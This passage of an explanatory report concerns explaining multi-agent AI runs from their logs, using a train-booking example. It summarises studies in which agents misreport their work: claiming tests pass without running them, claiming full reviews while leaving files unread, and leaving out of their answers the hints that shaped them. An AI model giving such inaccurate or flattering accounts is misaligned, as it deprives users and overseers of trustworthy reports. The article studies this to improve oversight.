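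Nakajima reports no test of whether any of this helps people understand a run, and the demonstration used only recorded model responses. The paper also does not settle how to order events when several agents write at once. If two agents in a system like the booking assistant change the shared plan at nearly the same moment, the order of their changes may be uncertain.

### What existing logs leave out

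Wang and colleagues compare methods of agent logging on ten features, grouped by where, what and how the software records.

| Dimension | Features |
|---|---|
| Where | The run as a whole; single calls to models or tools; communication between agents or components |
| What | Context (which agent, in what state); inputs and results; measurements such as time and cost; reasoning the agent wrote down; permissions |
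| How | From inside the agent's own software; from outside, by intercepting traffic at its boundaries |

The methods record in detail what each agent did, but they less consistently record how one agent's work reached another. For example, a log of the ticket run could have full entries for E3 and E4 and still not show that the search agent took its deadline from the calendar agent's note.

Event logs also include reasoning and permissions less often than inputs and results. Software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to deliberately attach the permission to it. The governance specialists who wanted to know who had allowed the assistant to spend £150 would often find no answer in the log. Any recorded reasoning needs separate treatment, because it is the agent's own account and may not match what produced the action.

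Most methods record from inside the agent's software, where the most context is available. A few record from outside, such as AgentSight, which monitors the traffic between an agent and its model and the agent's effects on the operating system without relying on the agent's code. An outside recorder can catch actions that an inside one misses, but its log may not show which agent acted or for what task. Few methods combine inside and outside recording.

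The survey compares published research, so commercial products may do better or worse. The gaps are still a problem for anyone explaining a multi-agent system to a non-expert, since the mistake in the ticket run happened in the handoff from one agent to the next.

### One log, several narratives

Even a complete log is written in terms that most readers can't use. One response is to generate several accounts from the same log, each in its readers' vocabulary. Researchers have developed this approach most fully for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which programmers build with explicit beliefs, goals and plans.

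*Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) proposes three levels of explanation, for developers, designers and users. Their 2025 paper, *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, develops the idea further. Their running example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner but must refuse after ten beers in a day. The table paraphrases their three accounts of a refusal and adds an equivalent for the ticket.

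| Reader | The robot refuses a beer | The assistant sets a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reasoning cycle 11 started; message arrived; plan selected; intention 59 created; message sent | Calendar agent called the message tool; model returned "10:00"; agent wrote to the shared plan |
| Designer | The goal "owner has beer" had no usable plan, so the robot switched to its plan for too much beer | The calendar agent formed the belief that the traveller is due at 10:00 |
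| User | The robot refused because the owner had reached the daily limit | The assistant took 10:00 as your arrival time from the host's message about coffee |

The developer's account of the refusal ends by listing the goal of the owner having a beer as achieved, even though the robot had refused. Apparently the program counts a goal as achieved once any plan for handling it has finished, even a plan to refuse. A developer would know this, but an owner who got no beer would reasonably conclude that the log was wrong.

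Yan and colleagues define each level as Lᵢ = ⟨Eᵢ, bᵢ, ρᵢ⟩, where Eᵢ is the set of events that can appear at that level. The function bᵢ links each event to the events one level down that justify it, and ρᵢ links it to the events at its own level that explain it. Above the lowest level, bᵢ cannot be empty, so the software cannot show a user a sentence unless something in the log supports it. This would be a useful rule for summaries written by language models, which often depart from the log. It ensures that a statement has a source, but not that the interpretation of the source is correct.

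The 2023 prototype produced the developer and designer accounts but not the user's. The researchers could write general rules for getting from code to beliefs and goals, because every agent in the programming language they used works in the same way. There are no such rules for getting from beliefs and goals to daily limits and deliveries, so someone has to specify what the system is for, which events matter to its users and which of those events explain which others. Yan and colleagues suggested taking this information, which is not in the log, from formal descriptions of the system's requirements. They described the user level as still under discussion.

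The 2025 paper works through a few user-level rules for the beer robot by hand and notes that different designers would write different rules. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) still listed the user level as future work in a May conference summary with the same title.

The tool also can't yet tell the traveller why an agent didn't do something else, only why it did what it did. It explains each agent separately, so people have to compare the explanations by hand to see how one agent influenced another. As of the 2025 paper, the researchers had not tested the tool with users.

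The missing level looks achievable for a booking assistant, because travellers care about a fairly short list of events, such as trains found, trains ruled out, the rule that excluded each one and the source of that rule. A builder could write this list quickly, though the exceptions would take longer. A general-purpose assistant that both books trains and files tax forms has no such list. Agents built on language models add another difficulty, because they don't store beliefs and goals as separate items that software can look up. Yan and colleagues think the framework could extend to such agents but have not shown it.

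### What recording costs

Storage is the easiest drawback to manage, but careless design can make it large. Agents' runs range from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). Suppose each step adds one portion of text and each step's input includes everything so far. A log that copies the full input every time then holds n(n + 1)/2 portions after n steps, which is 28 for seven steps and about 500,000 for a thousand. Storing each item once and referring to it by number avoids the repetition, and the lineage field needs those numbers anyway.

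Replaying long logs takes time. ActiveGraph cannot start from a saved midpoint, so it has to replay a million-event run from the beginning.

Builders could also record less, though they would have to guess which questions people will ask. Wang and colleagues suggest removing one type of record at a time to find the smallest set that still answers the question. Zhu and Pu did roughly this, and found that four of their five models were at least as accurate when tool inputs and changes of state were hidden. That result probably depends on the faults they planted, since inputs mattered a good deal in the failures that Chen, Wang and colleagues collected.

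Privacy is a harder problem, because the log has to include the wording of the host's message to explain E3 properly, and the host never agreed to appear in the traveller's booking records. The message might also have mentioned that the host would be coming straight from a hospital appointment. If the log includes every agent's input in full, that detail could end up in several entries, where support staff might read it.

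Blanking out all message content would protect the host but ruin the explanation. In Zhu and Pu's main test, models that saw the structure of a run with its content blanked out found the origin of a fault at most 0.5% of the time. The assistant could instead redact selectively, storing only the one sentence about coffee and a link to the full message in the traveller's own mailbox. The traveller could then check the wording, while a clerk in accounts would see only that the deadline came from a message. Payment details need similar treatment, because an explanation of E7 needs the price but not the card number.

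For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues similarly distinguish what a report should include from what companies should keep for investigators who ask. This limits who sees sensitive material but still requires someone to store it. An append-only log also fits poorly with the GDPR's right to erasure, which lets people have their personal data deleted in some circumstances. Personal text could be deleted if it were kept outside the log, with only a reference to it inside. But after a deletion, the run could no longer be replayed exactly, and part of the explanation would be gone.

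Some events are missing from a log because nobody thought to record them, and no budget or privacy policy solves that problem. The cleaning robot's designers, for example, might not have expected its position to matter. Kacianka and colleagues therefore want builders to be able to extend logs after release, so that if the robot breaks a second vase, the accident is easier to explain than the first. They treat everything unrecorded as unknown background that may still have affected the outcome, and accept that "We do not know" is sometimes the best available answer.

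In the ticket run, you can use the log to explain why the assistant dropped certain trains, but it has no record of trains the assistant never saw. If the timetable website showed only its first page of results, a £60 train arriving at 09:50 could have been on the second. A traveller who later finds that train will ask why the assistant didn't choose it, and won't find the answer in the log. Recording the exact search and the number of results returned would at least show where to look.

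## Checking the agent's own account against the log

A user can simply ask the assistant why the ticket cost £140, and it will answer at once in plain English, perhaps with "I bought the cheapest suitable train". A language model writes this answer the way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits what came before. It can't look up the computation that led to the purchase. If the event log is part of the conversation, the model can summarise it, and the answer is then accurate only if the summary is.

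### Why asking the agent is weak evidence

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models' explanations differ from the process that produced their answers. In one study it describes, researchers examined the internal computation of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with shortcuts that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, and left out the shortcuts.

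A 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers added a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose the hinted answer, often when they would have chosen a different one without the hint. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

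Those models are old now, but newer tests gave much the same results. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the model's working mentioned the hint but the answer a user would read did not. In 11.8%, neither did. The answer therefore mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases, so the working, if the log keeps it, is better evidence than the answer.

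Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, came closer to what a puzzled user does. They asked three models 50 questions, such as who the five greatest scientists of the 20th century were. Einstein was on almost every list. When they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to avoid the expected name, that name disappeared from most lists. They then asked why the name was missing, which is the same kind of question as "Why not the £45 train?"

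When the planted reason was plausible (for example, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name), the three models gave that reason 14%, 35% and 71% of the time. When it was hatred of humans, they gave it 1% to 18% of the time. Otherwise they mostly gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The researchers seem to have asked the question even when the name had stayed on the list, which would lower these rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. This is less likely to explain the low rates for the other two models, which nearly always dropped the name.

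*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) raises a reasonable objection to tests of this kind, arguing that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text must leave out most of what happened inside the model. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving the models more computation also made them mention hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

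This is a good reason not to call every omission a false explanation. But it doesn't help the traveller much, because the omitted factor may be the one they are asking about. An account of the £140 ticket that leaves out the host's message is useless to them, whether or not we call it false.

Asking the agent again may not settle the matter either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can differ between runs on the same input. One good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good.

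These experiments mostly concern a single answer, and nobody can directly observe what produced it. An agent's report on a task is easier to check because many of its claims are about actions, which the software has recorded.

### How much of the work a report covers

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) is the largest comparison of agents' reports with their logs. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions that real developers had with coding agents, with 355,942 tool calls in total. A session can leave three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of what it did, and its final message, which the paper treats as the self-report.

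They call the share of logged actions that the report doesn't refer to "omission":

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim in the report refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, omission averaged 0.906, meaning that reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average.

"Recoverability" is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. To estimate it, the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They then compared the list with the log. The average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented items, was 0.202.

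Both figures sound worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if one of them, such as "I updated every file", describes many actions. Likewise, a list of four correct actions would score 0.127 against a log of 59.

The final message may also describe only the developer's last request, while the log covers the whole session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions, including many from the same collection. It reports a median of five user messages in sessions with Claude Code, the tool used in 83% of the SWE-chat sessions. Much of what the final message omits is probably left out for brevity, which most readers want.

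More worryingly, omission hardly varied with how well the work had gone. The rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from a short, tidy report about whether there is a problem.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the original plan. For example, if the booking assistant had planned to compare fares on two websites but the second one failed to load, a report that drifts would still describe comparing both.

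They measured divergence, the share of planned steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order, and then a "repair" score:

repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

Here C(report, X) is the share of the report's actions that also appear in X in the same order. A positive repair score means that the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log. The median score over 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not favour the plan in general. But repair scores were higher in sessions that diverged more from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55), and in the sessions that diverged most, the reports tended to match the plan more closely than the log.

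Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If every planned step is in the log in the right order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the repair score cannot be positive. The further the agent departs from its plan, the more room there is for a positive score. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect, so the real drift may be weaker than the correlation suggests. The result concerns the order and type of actions and doesn't show that the reports were wrong about the outcome.

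The researchers used simple rules to match claims with actions when a claim named a file or command. They sent most of the other claims to a language model, which also decided whether the log supported each claim. The model failed when they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. It accepted 67% of the claims, while the researchers accepted 36%. They agreed with the model on only 56% of claims, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the researchers rejected.

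The model rated 35% of all claims unsupported. Because it was so lenient, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat that figure as a minimum and base no conclusions on it. The task was hard for people too. In an earlier round that allowed "partly supported" as an answer, they chose it 77% of the time.

All of this evidence comes from coding tasks. The researchers considered two collections of agents operating ordinary software, but one contained no prose from the agents and they did not process the other in time. Someone booking a train would probably get a report that covers more of the work, since there are fewer actions to cover. But a developer who doubts a report can run the code, and the traveller has no equally quick test.

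### How often the claims are wrong

Some of the claims in the hand-checked sample were plainly unsupported. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any. In another, the agent wrote that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how common this is in the same collection. They compared each of 435 reports with the related work that came before it, rather than comparing a final message with an entire session. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 13% had three or more such claims.

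They also sorted 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, though the agent had often done some real work. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another 12% were faulty technical explanations, which are the most worrying errors when a reader wants to know why something happened. Many of these presented a guess about a cause as an established fact.

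Agents' false reports mostly claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but an agent's report that it failed or only partly finished seems to deserve more trust than a report that it finished.

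The problem also occurs outside coding. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, including a software team's to-do list and a set of mathematical proofs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those runs it claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

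When the researchers required agents to delegate part of the work to other agents, more runs covered every file. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. When several agents share the work, the one that writes the report may have little information about what the others did. In the ticket run, the buying agent received one train and paid for it, so any account it gives of the missing £45 train is second-hand.

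Checking a report's claims also can't catch a decision that the report never mentions, such as treating coffee as a deadline. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for finding such decisions. The method groups log entries by what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. A second model then reads the grouped log and picks out choices that the user should verify. In a test on 100 real sessions, with users' later complaints as the answer key, grouping the log improved seven of eight models' scores for identifying the decision, but the best score was 0.52 out of 1.

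### Building an explanation from checked items

Another approach is to ignore the agent's final account and build an explanation from the log, checking each item before including it. Vineis and colleagues designed a pipeline for this. Their raters found many one-pass summaries unfaithful.

1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps and keeps what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.
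2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately.
3. At each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent treats as settled, judging by what the agent does next. It also proposes evidence for each requirement. Every proposal must point to an entry in the log.
4. Ordinary code discards any proposal whose pointer leads nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry. An optional test also asks whether the cited text really supports the requirement.
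5. Fixed rules compare what the agent treats as settled with the evidence, and give each requirement one of eight labels.
6. A second use of the language model, the narrator, turns the resulting structured report into prose. Its instructions allow it to use only items in that report.

The labels depend on three yes-or-no questions. Internal evidence is the agent's own text, such as its notes, and external evidence is what its tools returned.

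| Does the agent treat the requirement as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

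Vineis and colleagues count "ungrounded" and the three "missed" labels as mismatches between behaviour and evidence. They count the agent's behaviour as consistent with the evidence in the other four cases.

### "I bought the cheapest suitable train"

Given the traveller's request and saved departure rule, this claim contains at least two requirements.

One thing the assistant treated as settled when it paid was that the train would arrive in time for the meeting. The shared plan, the timetable (arrival at 09:35) and the calendar (meeting at 11:00) all support this, so the label "fully grounded" is correct.

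The other claim is that no cheaper train follows the departure rule and arrives in time. The assistant treated this as settled too, and its own note, "arrive by 10:00", supports it. The external evidence does not support it, because the £45 train also arrives before the meeting. The claim is false, but it passes because it is labelled "self-grounded", which counts as consistent with the evidence.

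The claim passes because the table records whether there is evidence for a requirement but has no place for evidence against it. The label is still a useful warning that only the agent's own note supports the claim. But that warning could disappear if a model misreads coffee as a deadline, as the calendar agent did. Because the host's message came from outside, the model would then count it as external evidence and label the claim "fully grounded".

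The log supports a longer claim: "Of the three trains I found, only this one leaves after 06:30 and arrives by 10:00. I took the 10:00 deadline from your host's message about coffee." From the word "suitable" alone, the traveller could not tell that the agent had applied these two conditions, one of which they might dispute.

### Results, and the leniency of model judges

Vineis and colleagues ran the pipeline on 548 logs of agents answering questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. A person built a reference version of the structured report by hand for 32 of these logs. The fidelity score is the share of requirements in the reference, counted across all steps, that the generated report reproduced without error.

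The pipeline scored 0.816, while the same language model scored 0.061 when it had to fill in the whole report from a single prompt. One wrong piece of supporting evidence counts as a miss, which partly explains why 74% of the single-prompt reports scored zero. The pipeline did worst, at 0.644, on logs from an outside collection. Those logs did not show calls to external tools explicitly, which is another reason to record these calls.

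People and a separate language model then rated the finished explanations. The table gives the share that each considered satisfactory overall.

| How the explanation was made | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 97% | 91% |
| Same narrator, but a structured report from a single prompt | 55% | 68% |
| Direct summary of the log | 22% | 83% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from checking the content, because the middle row uses the same narrator as the full pipeline. An appendix to the paper gives 31% rather than 22% for people's ratings of direct summaries, apparently because it includes a few more summaries, but the gap is still large.

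The model judge overrated the worst explanations the most. It flagged only 3 of the 18 direct summaries that people had rated badly. A company that relied on this judge would conclude that direct summaries were nearly as good as the full pipeline's explanations, and would not build the pipeline.

The judge did better when it had the pipeline's structured report and only had to decide whether an explanation matched that report. It caught 14 of the 16 explanations that people considered unfaithful to the log, but it also wrongly flagged about 20 of the 86 explanations.

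Yang and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they gave a model more structure. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, to find unfaithful claims in a report, and it found 60% of them. A version that checked the report claim by claim, using a list of typical errors, found 87%. When it flagged a problem, it was right 91% of the time, up from 79%.

Even a model that compares single claims with logged actions can be too lenient, as the one in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study was. They discovered this only because they checked a sample by hand, and anyone who uses a model as a judge should do the same.

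The evidence for the pipeline is still limited. The 32 logs that people assessed came from only 12 questions, and nobody tested whether readers understood the agent better afterwards. The approach also can't detect when an agent reached a wrong answer from evidence that seemed to support it.

### What self-reports are good for

Getting a self-report takes only one more message to the agent, while a pipeline needs a good log and several model calls for each explanation. There is also some evidence that self-reports contain real information.

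Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what a model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers calculated the gain as

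gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed. It ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also did slightly better than those written by other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. That suggests they contain something an outsider can't work out from the answer alone.

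But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. The tasks were also single judgements about short descriptions, which are very different from five agents booking a train. The result gives more support for using self-reports to learn an assistant's general habits than for trusting its account of a single purchase.

Self-reports may also contain intentions that the rest of the log doesn't record. E3 records what the calendar agent read and what it wrote, but not why the first led to the second. If the agent had written "the traveller will want to be there for coffee", the traveller would know which assumption to correct, which they couldn't learn from anything else in the seven events.

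A note written before the action is probably better evidence than an answer given afterwards, since models mention what influenced them more often in their working than in their answers. But few logs keep much of that working. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found it in only 11.5% of sessions, with a median length of 40 characters, so most of it was probably a summary. Asking a model to explain more can make it less accurate, as happened in studies that *From Plausible to Actionable* cites.

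An explanation can still use such a note if it makes clear whose account it is. For example, anyone with the log can check the statement "The calendar agent's note gives coffee with your host as the reason for the 10:00 deadline." If the explanation instead says "The deadline was 10:00 because you wanted coffee," it makes a claim about the traveller that the log can't confirm and that may be wrong.

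## Identifying causes from the log

An explainer that has checked every item against the log still has to decide which to mention. All seven events in the ticket run happened, but some did not affect the price.

### The but-for test

A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. Testing an event means removing it and working out what the system would have done. The table shows the results for four events in the ticket run, assuming that the other agents follow the same rules and the buying agent takes the cheapest remaining train.

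| Event removed | What the assistant buys | But-for cause of the £140 price? |
|---|---|---|
| E3: calendar agent writes "arrive by 10:00" | The £45 train | Yes |
| E4: search agent drops the £45 train | The £45 train | Yes |
| E5: preference agent drops the £95 train | The £95 train | Yes |
| E6: budget agent passes £140 | The £140 train | No |

The budget check comes right before the purchase but made no difference to the price, whereas the misread message added £95.

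Whether an event is a but-for cause depends on how the explainer words the outcome. E5 is a but-for cause of "the ticket cost £140", because without E5 it would have cost £95. But E5 is not a but-for cause of "the assistant didn't buy the £45 train", because the search agent had already dropped that train.

"Without" is also ambiguous. Removing E3 leaves the search agent with the 11:00 start from E2, and removing E6 means that nobody checks the budget. But if the budget agent had refused £140 instead, the traveller would have no ticket, so the approval at E6 did make a difference compared with a refusal. An explanation should state which alternative it is using for comparison.

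Some causes pass the test but don't help the explanation. For example, the traveller's own request passes, because without it there would have been no ticket purchase, but the traveller already knows about the request.

### Backups and double causes

Suppose a sixth agent checks the shared plan before the search. If the plan has no deadline earlier than the meeting, the sixth agent reads the host's message and adds "arrive by 10:00". In this run, it finds the calendar agent's deadline and does nothing. If the calendar agent's note (E3) were removed, the sixth agent would write the same deadline and the ticket would still cost £140. By the but-for test, the note therefore did not cause the price, although it contained the only deadline the search agent received.

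Now suppose there is no sixth agent, but the traveller has a saved preference for arriving an hour before meetings, and the preference agent also writes "arrive by 10:00" in the plan. Either one alone would rule out the £45 train. Removing one leaves the other in place, so neither passes the test, and the explanation is left without a cause for the deadline.

Kacianka and colleagues repeat computer scientist Judea Pearl's well-known example of a double cause. A court orders an execution, a captain signals to two riflemen, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. The prisoner would have died even if one rifleman had not fired, so neither shot is a but-for cause of the death. Multi-agent systems probably produce many cases like this, because builders give agents overlapping jobs so that one can catch what another misses.

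### Structural causal models and actual causes

Pearl and Joseph Halpern developed a definition of "actual cause" that covers both cases. It needs a structural causal model, which Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, write as ⟨U, V, M⟩. U is the context, the conditions that the analysis holds fixed. V is the set of variables that might be causes, and M is a set of equations that describe how the variables affect one another.

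For the ticket, the context includes the timetable, the 11:00 meeting and the host's message. Let C = 1 if the calendar agent treats coffee as a deadline, and R = 1 if the preference agent applies the rule on early departures. Three equations then give the price:

- deadline D = 10:00 if C = 1, otherwise 11:00
- trains left L = trains arriving by D, minus any that depart before 06:30 if R = 1
- price P = the lowest fare in L

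You can find out what would have happened by setting one variable by hand and recalculating whatever depends on it. The price is £45 with C = 0 and £95 with R = 0.

Halpern and Pearl's idea is that an event can be a cause even if removing it alone changes nothing, as long as it makes a difference once certain other events are fixed or changed too. That would let in almost anything without a further requirement, so the event must also be enough to produce the outcome when only some of those changes apply. Nashed and Goldman use the 2005 version, in which X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ under these conditions:

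- Condition 1: X = x and φ both hold in the actual run.
- Condition 2a: there is a set W of other variables, with values w, and a different value x′ for X, such that setting X = x′ and W = w makes φ false.
- Condition 2b: with X = x, φ stays true when any subset of W takes its values from w and any subset Z of the remaining variables keeps its actual values.
- Condition 3: no smaller part of X meets the other conditions.

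If W is empty, condition 2a is simply the but-for test.

In the case of the two notes, W is the preference agent's note, which we set to absent. Removing the calendar agent's note then lowers the price to £45. Restoring it returns the price to £140, whether or not the preference agent's note is present. The calendar agent's note is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the preference agent's.

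In the backup case, W is the sixth agent's action. That agent did nothing, so we keep it doing nothing when we remove the calendar agent's note. The result is then £45, so the note is a cause again.

Condition 2b keeps the sixth agent out of the explanation. If the calendar agent had written nothing, the price would have been £140 with the sixth agent switched on and £45 with it switched off, so switching it on meets condition 2a. But the sixth agent wrote nothing in the actual run. If we hold that fixed and remove the calendar agent's note, the price is £45 even with the sixth agent switched on. Condition 2b therefore fails, which is the right result because the sixth agent only stood by and did not cause anything.

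Testing one event by brute force in a run of n yes-or-no events takes up to 6ⁿ⁻¹ checks, which is 46,656 for seven events and about 600 trillion for 20. Each of the other n − 1 events can be outside W, or inside it with either value, which gives 3ⁿ⁻¹ settings for condition 2a. Each setting needs up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ checks for condition 2b. Nashed and Goldman reduce the work by removing irrelevant variables, limiting the size of W or sampling values for it. The last two shortcuts can miss causes.

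A more basic problem is obtaining the equations. Kacianka and colleagues start a causal diagram by drawing a node for every fact in the log. They add a solid arrow for each causal link they observed and a dashed arrow for each link that should exist, given what they know about the system and the world. They aim for a list of candidate causes that a person can judge, and don't expect this method always to identify a single cause.

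The three equations for the ticket are easy to write because they describe fixed rules. Nobody can write the equation for C, which would have to state when a language model will treat a remark about coffee as a deadline. The log records the value of C for only one run.

### Causes in an agent's planning

Nashed and Goldman avoid this problem by explaining agents whose planning is itself a set of equations. These agents use a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) for getting there. The agent works out how good each state is with

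V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It then chooses the action with the best expected result. Nashed and Goldman treat every quantity in this calculation as a variable in a causal model and search for the ones that caused the choice.

In one example, a robot crosses a grid towards one of several goals and may break down on the way. At one point it turns left, although a valuable goal lies ahead. The method finds three causes: the robot's time to failure (only two moves), its position on the grid, and its inability to get repairs on that square. Each cause gets a responsibility score, which is higher when more of its alternative values would have changed the action and when fewer other variables have to change first. The time to failure scores highest, at 0.85.

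The same method can expose a badly designed objective. In one scenario, the robot earns a small reward for each repair, and the method shows that the reward at one of the main goals does not affect the robot's choice. The robot plans to keep making repairs and never reach that goal.

Nashed and Goldman tested whether people like such explanations by showing 189 participants in the United States and Canada three short clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations of what the car had done, four from the causal method and three from older methods that use rules of thumb. When two explanations drew on the same kind of information, people preferred the causal one. For example, an explanation from one older method was that the car moved right "because the car was in the left lane". The causal version also included the facts that a collision in that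 lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

Participants also preferred explanations from an older method, which described the car's situation, to the causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities, so a formally correct cause can still be a poor explanation. The study measured preference and did not test whether anyone understood the car better.

### Reading reasons from a goal-plan tree

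Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, such as the beer-fetching robot, have explicit goals and plans, so software can look up their reasons without searching through hypothetical runs. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this with a goal-plan tree. The ends of the tree's branches are actions, and every other node is a goal. To pursue a goal, the agent either does everything on the branches below it or picks one of them, and each option can have a condition.

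Winikoff's example happens to be about coffee too. An agent can get poor free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good expensive coffee from a shop. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. To explain why it fetched the card, the software collects three kinds of reason from the tree:

- Desires are the goals above the action. The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
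- Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. The agent had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was out.
- Valuings are preferences over options that were available but that the agent did not take. It preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

That makes six reasons, and a question that names an alternative needs fewer.

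The tree gives the considerations that were relevant to the agent's choice, which is often what people want when they ask "why?". Not all of them have to be but-for causes, so an explanation shouldn't present each one as having changed the outcome. If Ann had been in, for example, the agent might still have gone to the kitchen, since nothing in its behaviour shows how it would have chosen between the two.

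In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues take the reasons for an agent's actions from a time-stamped record of the plans it carried out. This matters when an agent runs the same plan several times, because its beliefs may differ each time.

For the booking assistant, a tree could have "buy a ticket" at the top and the three trains as options, each with the conditions that it arrives by the deadline and leaves no earlier than 06:30. Software could then report which condition ruled out which train. But agents built on language models have no such tree. Winikoff and colleagues note that plans generated by language models lack a stable symbolic structure, which makes the reasons behind them harder to trace. For example, no programmer wrote the condition "the message mentions a time" into a plan for the calendar agent. A language model could write a plausible tree afterwards, but this tree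 would be another self-report.

### How well software finds the cause of a failure

For language-model agents, researchers have mostly used another language model to read the log and identify where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which is built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs. For each run, they named the agent responsible and the step with the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed those until they agreed.

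Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Giving it the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent (53.5% correct), while showing it one step at a time worked best for naming the step (14.2% correct). On the longest logs, all three methods named almost no steps correctly.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to find every error in a log. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs of agents that answered research questions or fixed software. The main score is the share of a model's reported errors that match an annotated error in both place and type (*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, 2026). The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research runs and 5% on the software runs. *AgentCompass* (2025) later scored 66% and 25% on place alone, compared with Gemini's 55%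 and 24%.

An error in TRAIL did not necessarily cause anything. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions make up 42% of TRAIL's errors, and many of the errors had little impact. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) suggests a more useful output for an explainer: a graph that separates odd events, errors and failed outcomes, and links each error to the failure it explains.

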